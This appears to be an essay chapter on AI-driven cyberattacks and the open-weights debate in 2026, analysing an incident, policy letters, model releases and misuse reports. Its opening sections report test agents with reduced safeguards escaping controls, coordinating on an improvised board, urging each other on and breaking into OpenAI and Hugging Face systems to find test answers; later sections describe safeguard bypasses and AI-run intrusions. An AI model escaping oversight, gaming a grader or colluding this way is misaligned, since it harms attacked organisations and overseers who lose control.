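The most alarming attack of that July came from closed models, and no person had ordered it. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack, and it meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got around those controls, shared discoveries on a message board they improvised, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

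The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the board again, but they decided the test could continue. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

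This was a limited loss of control, and people ended it. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had made very hard to give up on, and they had no plan to harm anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for using forbidden methods, which may have taught them to try such methods.

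The incident also bears on the hope that many AIs will restrain a dangerous one. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code there until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread among agents that could see one another's work.

Hugging Face's own AI helped staff notice the intrusion, and they then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) names GLM-5.2 as the open model staff ran on their own machines after closed models had blocked the work. This is an example of the defence Altman hoped for in 2015. But staff used GLM-5.2 only after the attackers had spent a weekend inside the company's systems. Developers of closed models could also give investigators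 special access in advance, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on such models.

Both sides of the wider debate can cite the incident. If one of the best-funded developers in the world missed the warnings for weeks, handing AGI to a single careful project may be less safe than it sounds. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests. On the other hand, OpenAI could lock away the weights of the model responsible, whereas nobody could lock away every copy of an open model, and OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

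Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governments should spend more effort on finding out what models do and less on deciding who may have them. A ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which an American company's model escaped in an American data center. Voluntary pre-release checks would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI had not reached that stage. The argument is right about that incident, but who has a model matters a great deal for misuse.

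### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, a group of technology companies published an open letter, which appears in full on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models at the time. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. Amodei replied within four days of the letter in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He agreed with more of it than the public quarrel suggested:

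| What the letter claims | What Amodei replied |
|---|---|
| Open weights let more organizations use advanced AI and keep control of their data and tools. | He agreed. |
| They increase competition, which spreads the gains from AI. | He agreed, at least for some uses. |
| Nobody can recall released weights, but prohibiting them is the wrong response. | Anthropic has never asked for a ban. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. |
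| Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. | Wide access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The opposite is at least as likely. |
| Outsiders can study open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. | Open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. |
| Distillation is a normal technique, and narrow laws can deal with its unlawful use. | He also wanted targeted laws, but to stop distillation on an industrial scale. |

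The letter adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because someone could break into them or they could fail in ways that outsiders can't see. Amodei did not answer this point, and the Hugging Face incident had just provided an example.

Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether a model is open makes no difference to that danger, since the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which he thought would also slow the training of dangerous models that American law can't regulate.

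Amodei is right that downloaded weights are little protection against a state with a much stronger model, and the signatories have no good answer to this. But the argument applies to the United States as well as to authoritarian states. Six weeks earlier, his own company had learned how easily the American government can decide who may use the best models. Keeping chips from China would leave even more of the world's AI under that government's authority, and he does not say in his reply what would restrain it.

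The two sides also disagreed about evidence. Amodei said that rigorous tests before release should settle whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. A benchmark such as ExploitBench can measure what a model is able to do, but not who benefits, because that depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Amodei also admitted that testing would have to be worldwide to work, including in China. He thought China might agree because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too.

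In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the positions of companies on both sides mostly follow their financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it has. OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting open-weight AI although they too sell mostly closed models. Their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than they seem, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

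### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested. If Z.ai tested Fable 5 with its public safeguards on, the comparison overstates GLM-5.3's relative ability.

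Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks. During that time, it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security companies access to the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

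Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them for almost anything. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion parameters, less than half the size of GLM-5.2, so people need less hardware to run it. The two-week delay is a good precedent, since a developer that tests first can still decide not to release. It did less to help defenders, because two weeks is very little time to repair thousands of flaws. Users can also remove the safeguards that Z.ai spent those weeks improving, as the company more or less conceded when it said it could not control how people modify the model.

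*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on September 29, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the two models were close in their ability to build attacks. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look reckless, but CAISI, the American government's testers, had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking in its September 17 assessment.

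Open models nearly repeated the April jump, which answers the question AISI had left open in the summer. They took four to five months, within the lag AISI had measured. Anthropic gave defenders that much time by limiting access to Mythos Preview. Its partners used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws, though the backlog VulnCheck described shows that repairs can be slow.

### Who used AI to attack

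Criminals quickly took an interest in the new models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published nine days after the release of GLM-5.2's weights, quotes a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around the model's safeguards.

The clearest evidence of what followed comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend their computers. On November 24 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Security testers had written such programs to check their clients' defences. Attackers can now run them cheaply by combining them with "cheap, capable open models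 or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar kinds of weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and could work without breaks. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. The agency said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

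The rise began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the NCSC did not name any model or say how many of the attackers used open weights and how many used resold access. Better attack software could also have caused a rise without any new model. The finding supports the claim that open weights make attacks cheaper, but it doesn't show how many fewer attacks there would have been without them.

Closed models were also used to do considerable harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to attack more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected one of the group's programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it escaped detection. The group stole more than 300,000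 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion gang broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the criminals stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The victim would have been the first to be billed and suspected. None of these hackers used Fable or Mythos models, so their AI was weaker than Anthropic's best.

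In these cases, Anthropic often stopped people only after they had done serious damage, which weakens the claim that closed development prevents misuse. But the cases are also evidence for the main advantage of closed development, which is that the developer can detect attackers and stop them. Nobody can write a comparable report about copies of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on private servers, so counting known cases will make closed models look worse than they are relative to open ones.

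### Ordinary crime and catastrophe

The cyberattacks that the NCSC and Anthropic describe were theft, extortion and espionage. They were serious for the victims but fell far short of mass death or lasting tyranny. It is unclear whether more such attacks make a catastrophe more likely.

An increase in ordinary attacks raises catastrophic risk if a small share of them could escalate into catastrophes. Suppose one attack in a million causes a catastrophe, such as a months-long blackout across a continent. If cheap AI raises the number of attacks from 10,000 a year to 100,000, the yearly risk rises from 1% to 9.5%, as it would with more actors in the many-actors calculation. But if the systems that people depend on to stay alive are well protected against familiar techniques, attacks that use only those techniques can multiply without adding much to the risk of catastrophe. The NCSC's findings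 fit this second case better, as long as the operators of those systems follow good practice.

Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes, but they wanted money, and extortionists need victims who can still pay. The few people who want mass destruction are a different group. The rise in crime since September is not evidence that more of them are trying, but it does suggest that they would find capable tools if they looked.

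The crime that Alexander predicted in August as an early warning happened when he expected it to, but by then developers had published the weights of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Hacking is also a poor guide to the risk of an engineered disease, the danger that worries most people on both sides. A hacker can try a downloaded model on a thousand targets the same evening, whereas someone who wants to make a virus still needs the laboratory skill that most participants in Active Site's trial lacked. Misuse in biology should therefore appear more slowly than misuse in hacking. It would also provide a less useful warning, because the first successful attack might not be small. If open models trail closed ones in biology by a few months, as SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 indicate, defenders would have that long to prepare. They can repair some software in that time, but Amodei expects defences against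 a pandemic virus to take years.
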